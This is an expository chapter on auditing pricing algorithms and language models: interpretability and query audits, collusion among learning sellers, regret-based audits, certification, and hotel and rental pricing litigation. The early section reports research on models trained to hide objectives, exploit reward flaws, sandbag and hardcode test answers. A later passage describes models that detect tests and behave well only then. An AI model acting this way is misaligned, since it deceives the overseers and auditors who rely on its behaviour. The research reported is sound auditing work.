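Several experiments have compared the two kinds of access by hiding something in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted an unusual relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI.

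When Astra had only a printout of the weights, it found the relationship every time in networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, whether the tool gave access to the weights or only returned the network's predictions. On the largest networks, Astra's descriptions accounted for 96 to 98% of the variation in the predictions with either kind of access.

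In a second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on real records from a trial of stroke patients. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted error, such as a reversed risk factor or a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated. Using queries alone, Astra found the error in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the same model, so the fairer count is 23 of 24 models. Two of the unflawed models were neural networks, and for these the researchers also gave Astra the weights. Its descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% without them.

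Astra's result of 23 out of 24 is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, the planted errors were large, and a script written for the purpose found all 24. Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unflawed models, and 15% of its checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

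Both studies were about what a model computes, its response rule, which is the kind of question queries are best suited to answer. The models had at most 25 inputs and no memory of earlier cases. For a pricing network of similar size, an authority could reasonably expect to learn the response rule without the weights, but the studies provide no evidence that queries would reveal the mechanism.

Hidden objectives are a harder test, because developers can train the model to conceal them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hide that it was exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded answers. Human teams then investigated the model without being told what it was hiding. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also mentions another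 exercise from 2025, in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run as often as they liked. They made 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from fictional reports that described it. The researchers then trained all the versions not to confess. The investigator questioned each model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

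With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the internals. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. A similar tool that had the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and another that had it continue an answer someone else had begun for it reached 51.6%.

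The internal tools did less well. One was meant to make the model more honest. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between honest and dishonest answers, then added that difference while it was replying. Success fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Investigators can make this kind of error when they change a variable without checking that it represents what they think it does.

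Other internal tools helped with some models. Among models that had learned from fictional reports and received the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The investigator discovered that one of the models trained on reports was biased against the regulation of AI in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 when it could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a second model that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two query tools.

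The internals did hold some useful information. One model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. The successful query tools also required control over the exact text the model received, which customers of a commercial service may not have. The investigator only had to name the behaviour, so even a perfect score would not have shown what caused it.

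### Looking inside a pricing program

Sellers run by language models are an obvious place to try methods that examine a model's internals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) built such sellers on DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, but studied only prices and reasoning text. They argue that even the most advanced internal methods cannot fully explain how such a model turns inputs into outputs, and that the only feasible way to diagnose it for now is to measure outcomes.

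An investigator can test a narrow claim about a model without explaining all of it, so the second claim doesn't follow from the first. In these experiments, the prompt stated how far ahead each seller should plan. Two patient sellers charged about 22% more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged roughly the competitive price. An investigator could look for the activations that differ between the two prompts, copy them from a short-sighted seller into a patient one, and see whether its price falls. If it did, she would have evidence that the planning horizon affects the seller's price through those activations, but she still wouldn't know whether the patient seller was trying to deter its rival.

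Q-learning sellers are much easier to inspect, because their mechanism is known and every number in it has a defined meaning. Suppose that in the three-price game, the row for "I charged H, my rival charged M" holds 6.30 for L, 6.25 for M and 6.10 for H. The investigator reads the row and predicts L. She then changes 6.30 to 6.20 and predicts M. Both predictions are certain to be right, and there is no other explanation of the mechanism to rule out.

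The row still doesn't show why L has the highest number. L's lead of 0.05 could have arisen because drops to L kept the rival from cutting again, or by chance early in training. To find out, she would have to retrain the program, as in the earlier test for deterrence.

The investigator also can't tell from the seller's table what the rule is worth to its owner, because that depends on the rival. Suppose the rival cuts to M once and would have gone back to H whatever the seller did. If the seller drops to L instead of matching the cut, it earns 0.368 in the next period instead of 0.410, with no later benefit. Now suppose the rival would cut to M every second period unless the seller responded by dropping to L. A seller that only matched the cuts would alternate between earning 0.220 and 0.410, an average of 0.315. A seller whose single drop to L ended the cuts would earn 0.337 in every later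 period. The seller's 27 numbers can be identical in the two cases, so the investigator has to run the seller against its actual rival.

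## Can harmful pricing be identified without knowing the reasons for it?

A customer who pays H loses the same amount whether the seller is deterring its rival or following a table entry left over from training. An authority that mainly wants to protect customers might therefore look for the harm itself and ignore the seller's reasons. Checking whether the program reads competitors' prices would miss some cases, because sellers can reach supracompetitive prices without seeing each other's prices.

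### Experiments that happen to coincide

Many pricing programs, called bandit algorithms, learn only from the profit they earn at the price they charge. A common one, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), uses no randomness. It tracks the average profit earned at each price, adds a bonus that shrinks the more often it has tried that price, and charges the price with the highest total.

The table shows what a seller in the three-price game earns in one period.

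| Seller's price | Rival at L | Rival at M | Rival at H | Average if the rival picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.223 | 0.310 | 0.368 | 0.300 |
| M | 0.185 | 0.304 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
| H | 0.118 | 0.220 | 0.337 | 0.225 |

Suppose both sellers run identical copies of UCB. They earn the same profits, so they try the same prices in the same order. Each program records a profit of 0.223 for L, 0.304 for M and 0.337 for H, so H looks best. Neither program ever records the 0.410 that a seller earns by charging M while its rival charges H, because the two always charge the same price. If the sellers had experimented independently, H would have looked worst. Once both had dropped it, L would have averaged 0.266 and M 0.245, and prices would have ended at L.

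Hansen, Misra and Pai found in 2021 that two UCB sellers reach high prices through correlated experiments of this kind if their profits contain little random variation, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026). More variation would make the two sellers' averages diverge, and their experiments would become less correlated.

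Bichler and colleagues tested how easily the effect disappears by running UCB and several other bandit algorithms in markets with different kinds of demand. Among the bandit algorithms, high prices lasted only when a few sellers all used the same version of UCB. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers, and prices soon reached the competitive level when different algorithms competed. An authority worried about this mechanism would do better to check whether competitors run the same software than whether the software reads competitors' prices.

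### Estimates that go wrong together

Adding random experiments doesn't always solve the problem. Banchio and Mantegazza studied Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices and store just one value for each action. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) reports their finding that two such programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they explore rarely enough. Chica and colleagues attribute this to persistent, correlated errors in the two programs' estimates, which Banchio and Mantegazza call "spontaneous coupling".

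A simplified case with only L and H shows how the errors can keep prices high. The learning rate is 0.15, and the programs give no weight to future profit. Both programs start with a value of 0.32 for L and 0.30 for H.

1. Both charge L and earn 0.223. After two periods the value of L has fallen to 0.293 in both tables, so both switch to H.
2. Both now earn 0.337 a period, and the value of H climbs towards that figure. The value of L stays at 0.293, although L would earn 0.368 against a rival at H, because a program updates only the price it charges.
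3. One seller tries L at random. Its value for L rises to 0.304, still below the value of H, so it goes back. The rival earned only 0.118 that period, which lowers its value for H to 0.304. That is still above 0.293, so it stays at H.

If the seller had tried L twice in a row, the rival's value for H would have fallen to 0.276 and the rival would have switched to L. The high price therefore lasts when experiments are rare but not when they are frequent. Banchio and Mantegazza also proved that the collusion disappears if the programs update the values of all their actions every period.

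Conjeaud studies two firms that each choose strategically how much their programs explore. He proves that, in every equilibrium, both firms earn more than they would under one-shot competition. The result covers a class of games that includes price competition between differentiated products. In his simulations, each firm has some incentive to explore more than is best for the two firms together, because the program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable. The extra exploration lowers the firms' profits, but they stay above the competitive level.

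### Ignoring rivals can be a mistake

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales. In one of their simulated markets, each seller sells on average

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

and has no costs. An "oblivious" seller leaves out the rival's price and fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. If the rival's price happened to move by r whenever the seller's own price moved by 1, the fitted slope will be −1 + 0.4r instead of −1. A seller whose price rises coincided with its rival's will have lost few customers, and will underestimate how many it would lose by raising its price alone. If r is the same for both sellers and they settle on the same price, that price is

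2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

With r = 0 this gives 1.56, the competitive price. With r = 1 it gives 2.08, the price that maximises their joint revenue.

Wu and Zeevi prove that when sellers reduce their price experiments too quickly, average prices still converge, but to a level that varies by chance from run to run. In their simulations, most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule, but prices clustered near it when the schedules differed. If oblivious sellers keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level, but the experiments permanently cost the sellers some revenue.

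Sellers that include the rival's price in their estimates reach the competitive price without this lasting cost, and they earn more than oblivious ones. Wu and Zeevi therefore regard the high prices as failures to learn, and conclude that ignoring competitors does not reliably lead to collusive prices. Their result also undermines the shortcut of treating the use of rivals' prices as a sign of harmful pricing, because in this market reading those prices helps sellers to compete. But their informed sellers only forecast the rival's next price and choose the best response to it, so the result doesn't show that programs that can plan further ahead are harmless.

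Programs that do take rivals' prices as input can also keep prices high without punishing anyone. Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learning sellers whose tables start at zero have a positive chance of settling permanently on a high price. Their proof uses the case where every firm charges that price throughout the experimental phase, so no firm tries a lower price and learns that undercutting is profitable. This is spurious collusion, as defined earlier. The same argument works for the competitive price, so where the sellers end up depends on chance. The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. With 15 prices and two sellers, the chance that both start on one particular price is 1 in 225.

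### What "it does not use competitors' prices" establishes

If a firm proves that its frozen program has no input for competitors' prices, the program cannot follow the drop-to-L rule as written, but it may still react to a price cut indirectly. In the standard market, a seller at H sells 0.365 units a period if its rival is also at H, but only 0.237 if the rival is at M. A program that takes its own sales as an input could detect the cut and respond. A program that is still learning could get the same information from its profits, as in the example where two tries of L drove the rival away from H.

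The firm's proof is therefore good evidence about one input, weaker evidence about reactions, and almost no evidence about whether its prices are competitive.

### Asking whether another price would have paid

An authority can examine a seller's prices without knowing the reasons for them. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on the idea that a competing seller charges roughly whatever earns it the most against its rivals' current prices. If a seller keeps charging H when M would earn it more, it is not competing in this sense, whatever its reasons.

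The audit measures *calibrated regret*, the average profit that a seller forgoes by not replacing each price it used with the best alternative for the occasions on which it used it. Over T periods,

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in period t, and σ is a replacement rule such as "M instead of H, and L as before". The profit from charging p in period t is uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p), where c is the seller's cost per unit and xₜ(p) is the amount it would have sold at that price, given what its rivals charged.

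Suppose a seller charges H on half the days and L on the other half. The table shows its daily profit at each price. Bold marks the price it charged.

| Days | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 | 7 | **5** |
| Second half | **6** | 3 | 1 |

The seller averages 5.5. It would have averaged 4 by charging L every day, 5 by charging M, and 3 by charging H, so no single price would have done better. But if it had charged M whenever it charged H, and kept L on the other days, it would have averaged 6.5, so its calibrated regret is 1.

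A simpler measure, *external regret*, compares the seller only with the best single price. Here it is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, so the seller would pass easily. Hartline and colleagues reject this measure because a seller that knows something about demand can use the profit from that knowledge to offset the profit it gives up by colluding. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. They collude at 0.66, but one of them can recognise customers who would pay at most 0.50 for either product, and it charges those customers 0.30. No single price would have earned this seller more, so its external regret is not positive. Its calibrated regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

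*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* makes a stronger case against external regret. It constructs a market in which neither seller has any special knowledge, and one seller manipulates the other's learning program into charging supracompetitive prices in a constant fraction of periods. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, yet their external regret goes to zero.

### No credit for fear of retaliation

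When both sellers in the three-price game charge H, each has a calibrated regret of 0.073, the difference between the 0.410 that M would earn and the 0.337 that H earns. This regret is the same whether they follow "always H", the matching rule or the drop-to-L rule, because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed. A seller therefore can't excuse its high price by arguing that a cut would have started a price war. Hartline and colleagues intend this because they regard prices that depend on rivals' later reactions as collusive. The two UCB sellers that coincided at H would also fail the test.

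The measure is less sensitive to moderately high prices. If both sellers charge M, the best replacement is L, which earns 0.310 instead of 0.304, so their regret is only 0.006. An authority that tolerated regret of up to 0.01, to allow for honest learning errors, would pass them. A finer grid of prices would raise their regret, but only to about 0.017.

Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion, because a badly designed program can fail without helping any rival. Hartline and colleagues accept this but argue that an authority can require sellers to pass the audit, because algorithms that achieve low calibrated regret against any rivals already exist. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* adds that an audit result applies to one run of a program in its market, not to the program itself.

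### The records an auditor needs

The formula uses the sales that the seller would have made at prices it did not charge. For the audit to estimate these, the seller must choose its prices partly at random and record each period's price, the amount sold, and the probability of choosing each price. The auditor then divides the sales at a price by the probability of that price. Suppose a seller charges M one time in ten and sells 0.4 units whenever it does. The period at M counts as 4 units and the other nine count as 0, so the average is 0.4, which is the correct amount.

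This works only for prices that have some chance of occurring, so the 2024 audit required the seller to give every price a positive probability in every period. But an honest shop may want to charge 2.99 and never 3.00, and many firms could not supply exact probabilities. The refined audit drops the requirement and assumes the worst about any price the seller never used. It calculates the highest regret compatible with the records and passes the seller if that is low.

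The worst case can be severe for a seller with steady prices. In the standard market, a seller at L whose rival is also at L sells 0.471 units. If it has never charged H, the audit can't rule out that it would have sold just as much at H, because the only assumption is that sales don't rise with price. Its profit would then have been 0.436 instead of 0.223. A perfectly competitive seller could therefore fail the audit until it had tried higher prices and recorded the lost sales. Hartline and colleagues show that any program with low regret can gather the necessary data through experiments that reduce profit only slightly.

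The audit uses prices from the real market, so the authority doesn't have to read the program's code or guess which test situations matter. A program also can't pass by behaving well only in a test.

### A seller can pass by seeming to have higher costs

Profit depends on the seller's cost, which an authority may know only within a range. The audit gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by using the cost in that range that makes the seller's regret lowest.

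Suppose both sellers charge H and have a true cost of 1. If their cost were 1.35, a seller whose rival charged H would earn 0.210 at H, 0.205 at M and 0.096 at L, so H would be the best response. An authority that knew only that the cost was between 1 and 1.40 would calculate a regret of zero and pass both sellers. If it knew that the cost was at most 1.10, it would find a clearly positive regret.

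*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* confirms the problem in simulations where Q-learning sellers reached supracompetitive prices. The programs used their true costs and were not designed to mislead anyone. The audit found high regret when it was given a narrow, accurate range of possible costs, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. The paper proposes investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry. When sellers enter their costs into software supplied by a platform, Hartline and colleagues suggest judging the prices against those recorded costs.

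The model also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout. A petrol station's wholesale price changes often, so an auditor would need to record those changes or examine short periods, which contain less data. Even if the auditor has the right cost, a seller can pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less, because the audit assumes the seller knows only what can be inferred from its prices.

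### Coordination that one firm's records don't reveal

A seller can also cause harm through how its prices line up with competitors' prices, even if its own prices look normal. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, using auctions where programs bid for an item and the seller receives the highest bid.

Suppose two bidders each bid 4 half the time and 6 half the time. If they bid independently, at least one of them bids 6 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 5.5 on average. If they always make the same bid, the seller receives only 5 on average. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. Similarly, if two shops each charge 4 half the time and 6 half the time, customers who always buy from the cheaper shop pay 4.5 on average if the prices are independent and 5 if they move together.

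Xu and colleagues prove that no test based only on one bidder's history can detect this conduct. A test that wrongly flags 5% of independent bidders will also flag exactly 5% of coordinated ones, however much data it has. The proof assumes that the shared signal behind the bids changes independently from one auction to the next, because a signal that persisted would leave a pattern in each bidder's own record.

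The paper's title describes price-level audits as "blind by construction", but this is true only of audits that examine firms one at a time. In the example, the average winning bid falls from 5.5 to 5. An auditor who knew what independent bidders would have paid could notice the difference, though that benchmark is hard to establish in a real market.

The bidders don't need to communicate, because two programs built on the same language model may respond to public information in similar ways. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from 19 developers, each with three different prompts. After they removed the part of each bid that the auction's visible features could explain, the bids of two programs based on the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for programs based on different models. The correlation within a model was weaker at a higher "temperature", a setting that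 makes the model's answers more random.

A correlation of 0.053 is small, and the harm from it would probably be small too. Even a much larger correlation would be hard to identify as coordination, because honest bidders' bids can also be correlated. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in auctions for assembling blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A test that flagged no more than 5% of the pairs they treated as honest would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. More data doesn't lower this threshold, because the correlations among those pairs are real, not sampling noise. They estimate that five coordinated bidders with correlations in roughly this range could reduce the sellers' revenue by 5 to 11%. These bidders don't use language models, so the two experiments show separately that the conduct is possible and that it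 would be hard to detect.

In the simulations, a regret audit lenient enough to pass independent bidders would also pass coordinated ones. Coordinated bidders have positive calibrated regret because each could gain by bidding somewhat differently, but independent bidders whose bids contained random noise had more. The measured gain from changing bids was 0.0193 for independent bidders and 0.0047 for almost perfectly coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues checked this pattern across many simulated markets but have not proved it in general. The pattern also depends on the unexplained variation in bids being noise and not a sensible response to something the auditor can't see.

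They recommend that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to detect coordination. In one day of the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 known or apparent operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised a standard measure of concentration from 0.066 to 0.228. This measure is calculated by squaring each bidder's share of the auctions in which it led and adding the results. The count can show that a market has fewer real competitors than it seems to, though it doesn't prove that anyone coordinated.

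### Certifying a program before it sets prices

All these audits examine prices that customers have already paid. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes testing language-model sellers before firms may use them. Riemer and colleagues would have authorities presume that such sellers collude, and require the firm to show through their behaviour that they don't. They leave the design of a full test to others but set out some requirements:

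- The test situations must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.
- The examiner must judge the seller by its prices and profits, not by its instructions or its reasoning text. Low profits alone are not enough, because a seller can also earn little by charging far too much, as the sellers told not to collude did.
- The seller must face a variety of opponents, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete.
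- The certificate must apply to a fixed prompt. Further training, extra instructions or changes to the model's internals would void it.

One objection is that simulated markets are too simple to predict what happens in real ones. Riemer and colleagues reply that this objection would rule out every simulation, and that real markets offer more opportunities to coordinate, such as predictable seasons and stable sets of competitors. The reply is only partly convincing, because real markets may also have more sellers and more varied software, and Bichler and colleagues found that both made high prices less likely with bandit algorithms. A certificate would be more credible if the simulated market resembled the firm's own, but the firm might then need a separate certificate for each product and region.

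Critics also ask why software should face a stricter standard than a human manager, who may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and follow them. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates this behaviour because people find it hard to sustain high prices without communicating, and that software removes this difficulty. This is a reason to treat software differently only where it coordinates more easily than people do. A presumption that covers every reasoning model would also burden firms whose programs compete. It would be easier to defend if the test were cheap and competitive sellers rarely failed it, but no one has yet built a test whose cost and error rate could be checked.

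Whether a test detects harmful pricing can depend on which opponents the examiner chooses. An examiner who used only unfamiliar opponents would have passed the Q-learning sellers whose high prices collapsed when researchers matched them with new opponents. Testing a seller against copies of itself would help if competitors were likely to use the same model, but it would not show what the seller might learn from months of dealing with one particular rival.

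A model may also detect the test, price competitively while it lasts, and raise its prices afterwards. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits only under test conditions. They don't expect the model's reasoning text to reveal this, so they suggest using probes to check whether the model's activations represent the situation as a test, and altering the activations so that the model behaves as it would in use. The examiner would then need access to the model's internals after all, and some assurance that the probe had found the right variable.

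A different proposal would restrict the program while it is in use. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Chassang and Ortner suggested in 2023 that sellers attach a "pricing wrapper" to their programs, a second program that ensures the combined system has low regret. The wrapper would need the seller's true cost. Otherwise, it could allow the same high prices that would pass an audit using too wide a range of costs.

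## What do courts and competition authorities have to know about an algorithm's reasons?

A seller can fail a regret audit without breaking American cartel law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts read this as requiring an agreement. A plaintiff who accuses two firms of fixing prices therefore has to show what courts call a "meeting of minds" between the firms' managers, so the intent at issue is usually the firms' and not the algorithm's.

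Much of the evidence for an agreement lies outside the software, and an investigator can collect it without submitting any queries. Contracts and data flows show whose information reaches the software. Override rules show how free a manager was to ignore its advice, and messages may show what she knew about her competitors' plans.

Prices above the competitive level do not violate Section 1 without an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained why parallel prices alone are not enough to show an agreement. In a market with few sellers, each knows that its rivals would match a price cut, so all may independently keep their prices high. A plaintiff with no direct evidence of an agreement must also allege "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's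 own interests, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

Conduct against self-interest resembles calibrated regret, but American courts, unlike the regret audit, consider a seller's fear of retaliation. If a firm in a concentrated market kept its price high because it feared a price war, the high price may be weak evidence of an agreement.

### Two appeals over the same software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate cases claiming that competing casino-hotels had used Rainmaker, a family of pricing programs owned by the software company Cendyn, to raise room rates. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, becoming the first federal appeal court to let such claims survive a motion to dismiss, according to *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an advisory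 from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a court assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. The account that follows therefore contains no findings about what the hotels or Cendyn did.

The Atlantic City guests allege that each hotel continuously sent its current, non-public room prices and occupancy to Rainmaker. The software allegedly combined these with the same kind of data from competitors, calculated a rate for each hotel several times a day, and loaded it into the hotel's booking system. The guests also allege that every hotel knew the others were doing this.

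According to the complaint, Cendyn said its clients charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. Both sides agree that the hotels could override a recommendation. The guests allege that Cendyn discouraged overrides by reserving them for "need and extreme circumstances", limiting which staff could make them, and scoring each hotel on how often it made them.

A high acceptance rate is good evidence that the hotel followed the software's response rule in practice. It is weaker evidence of an agreement, because a hotel that bought a good forecasting tool for its own use might also accept nine recommendations in ten. The evidence of an agreement is stronger if each hotel also knew that its rivals were following advice based on everyone's private data. The Third Circuit relied on that combination, and added that the claim might well have failed if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommended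 prices.

The Las Vegas guests had a weaker case on this point. The trial judge found that they had not plausibly alleged that the hotels exchanged confidential information through the algorithm. On appeal they dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the licences left each hotel free to set its own prices. The Third and Ninth Circuits were mostly answering different questions, although Arnold & Porter's subtitle describes the Third as breaking from the Ninth.

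### Did the hotels have another reason to raise prices?

The guests argue that casino-hotels should be especially keen to fill their rooms, because people who stay there also gamble. Yet according to their complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The Third Circuit reasoned that hotels would have kept their rates up only if they knew that their rivals would not undercut them, and wrote that it could "think of no other explanation".

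There are other possible explanations. The hotels may have discovered independently that they had been charging too little for rooms. Official reports cited in the opinion also show that rooms rose from about 11% of the industry's revenue in one report to 19% in a later one, while the casinos' share fell from 72% to 55%. The opinion also describes how sellers in concentrated markets can avoid undercutting each other without agreeing to. One of the defendants, the Hard Rock, doesn't fit the alleged pattern, because its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

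The guests did not have to exclude these explanations at this stage. They also allege that a Cendyn vice president publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that Cendyn led discussions with industry managers about avoiding price wars. If the guests can prove that the hotels' managers took part in those discussions and agreed to follow the recommendations, they will have evidence of purpose that records of room rates could not provide.

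### Why the guests did not have to explain the software

The trial judge had dismissed the Atlantic City case partly because the complaint did not adequately show how Cendyn used the data it received. The Third Circuit held that this amounted to expecting the guests to explain proprietary software before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. The court said it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that the ruling does not decide whether any defendant broke the law.

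This seems right for a black-box case, since otherwise a firm could defeat a claim by keeping its program secret. But the opinion also relies partly on the general tendency of pricing algorithms to use collective data. That is weak evidence about a particular product, because many pricing programs use only their owner's data and public prices.

Discovery could let the parties test the program instead of relying on the general claim. Suppose an expert obtains a frozen copy of the program. She enters one hotel's data, keeps all public information the same, and changes only a rival's private occupancy from 90% to 60%. If the recommended rate changes, the program uses the rival's confidential data. If it doesn't, she has to try other situations before she can conclude much.

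Even a thorough test of this kind could fail to detect that a program was trained on rivals' data. The program might have learned how guests respond to prices from every hotel's private records, but take only one hotel's data as input when it sets a rate. Changing a rival's occupancy would then have no effect, even though the pricing rule came from pooled data. To detect the pooling, the expert would need the training records, or would have to retrain the program without the rivals' data and compare the results.

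The opinion ends with a question Maureen Ohlhausen asked as acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Would it be acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge? If not, she suggested, an algorithm probably shouldn't do it either. The comparison depends on what Bob receives, whom he advises, and whether they have agreed to listen, so it doesn't require a theory of how he thinks.

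The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group supporting the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same Excel formulas would also be breaking the law. The court replied that the guests had alleged much more than the use of identical software. This distinction protects businesses that use ordinary tools, but it probably also protects the sellers whose identical bandit algorithms lead them both to high prices when their experiments coincide, because those algorithms exchange no information.

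### Rules about the data that go in

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a consensus is emerging among American courts. Claims of an agreement among users of pricing software can survive a motion to dismiss if the plaintiffs allege that competitors gave the software company sensitive, non-public data, which it pooled to make recommendations. Courts dismiss claims that don't involve pooling. The main question at this first stage is therefore input dependence, which is the easiest fact about a black box to test.

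The litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, has also centred on data. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop its software from using competitors' non-public, competitively sensitive data when it calculates rents. It could still train its models on such data if they were at least 12 months old. These two limits cover both routes that the hotel expert would have to check. The settlement also covered the response rule by requiring RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices.

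The litigation continued after that settlement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department reached a proposed consent decree with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026. A federal court allowed a group of state attorneys general to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords, and the District of Columbia secured further settlements in its own case.

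On 22 September 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go, and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information. Morrison Foerster report that he also cautioned against reading too much into the Atlantic City ruling. That ruling came at the pleading stage of a private civil case, whereas in a criminal case the government must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

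*AI and collusion*, advice published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, goes further. It tells businesses to make sure that competitors' sensitive information does not influence their pricing tools "in any way", even if the businesses never see it themselves. Taken literally, this covers even a program that cuts its owner's price in response to a rival's confidential vacancy data, though economists care a great deal about whether the price goes up or down.

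The CMA also warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody has told the firm so and it did not want high prices. The CMA suggests that firms may need to audit their input data and statistical methods, and to test how language-model sellers respond to different wordings of their prompts.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another party to adopt the price it recommends. Merely using one is not an offence. Evidence about the data an algorithm uses can show that the law applies, and evidence about override rules and penalties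 may show whether there was coercion. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

Rules about data are practical because auditors can check them, but they leave a large gap. Two learning programs that use only public prices, like the Q-learning sellers in the standard market, can keep prices high without pooling data.

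### Prohibiting certain pricing rules

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that collusion between programs that choose their pricing rules without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because the managers have not agreed to anything. He proposes making certain pricing algorithms unlawful in themselves so that the law covers such cases.

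Harrington's argument starts from a difference between people and software. When managers collude tacitly, the plan to punish a price cut exists only in their heads, so courts look for the communication that produced it. A program's pricing rule is stored in a computer. An authority could read the code for a prohibited property, or feed the program various prices and observe how it responds. He leaves the list of prohibited properties to future research. Researchers would train programs in simulated markets, look for properties that are common when prices end up high and rare when they end up competitive, and check that a ban would not also prevent efficient pricing.

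Reading the code would work as a method of detection for a hand-written rule such as "if the rival was below H, charge L". For a Q-learning seller, the authority would do better to test how the program responds to each pair of past prices.

A ban on response rules would avoid the dispute about whether learned retaliation is punishment, because the authority would not have to show what the retaliation was for. The programmer who wrote a drop to L as a precaution against faulty data would have to find another precaution, which might be reasonable to ask of her. A ban on the matching rule would be much harder to defend. Matching also makes some price cuts unprofitable, but shops have long matched their competitors' prices, and customers often benefit.

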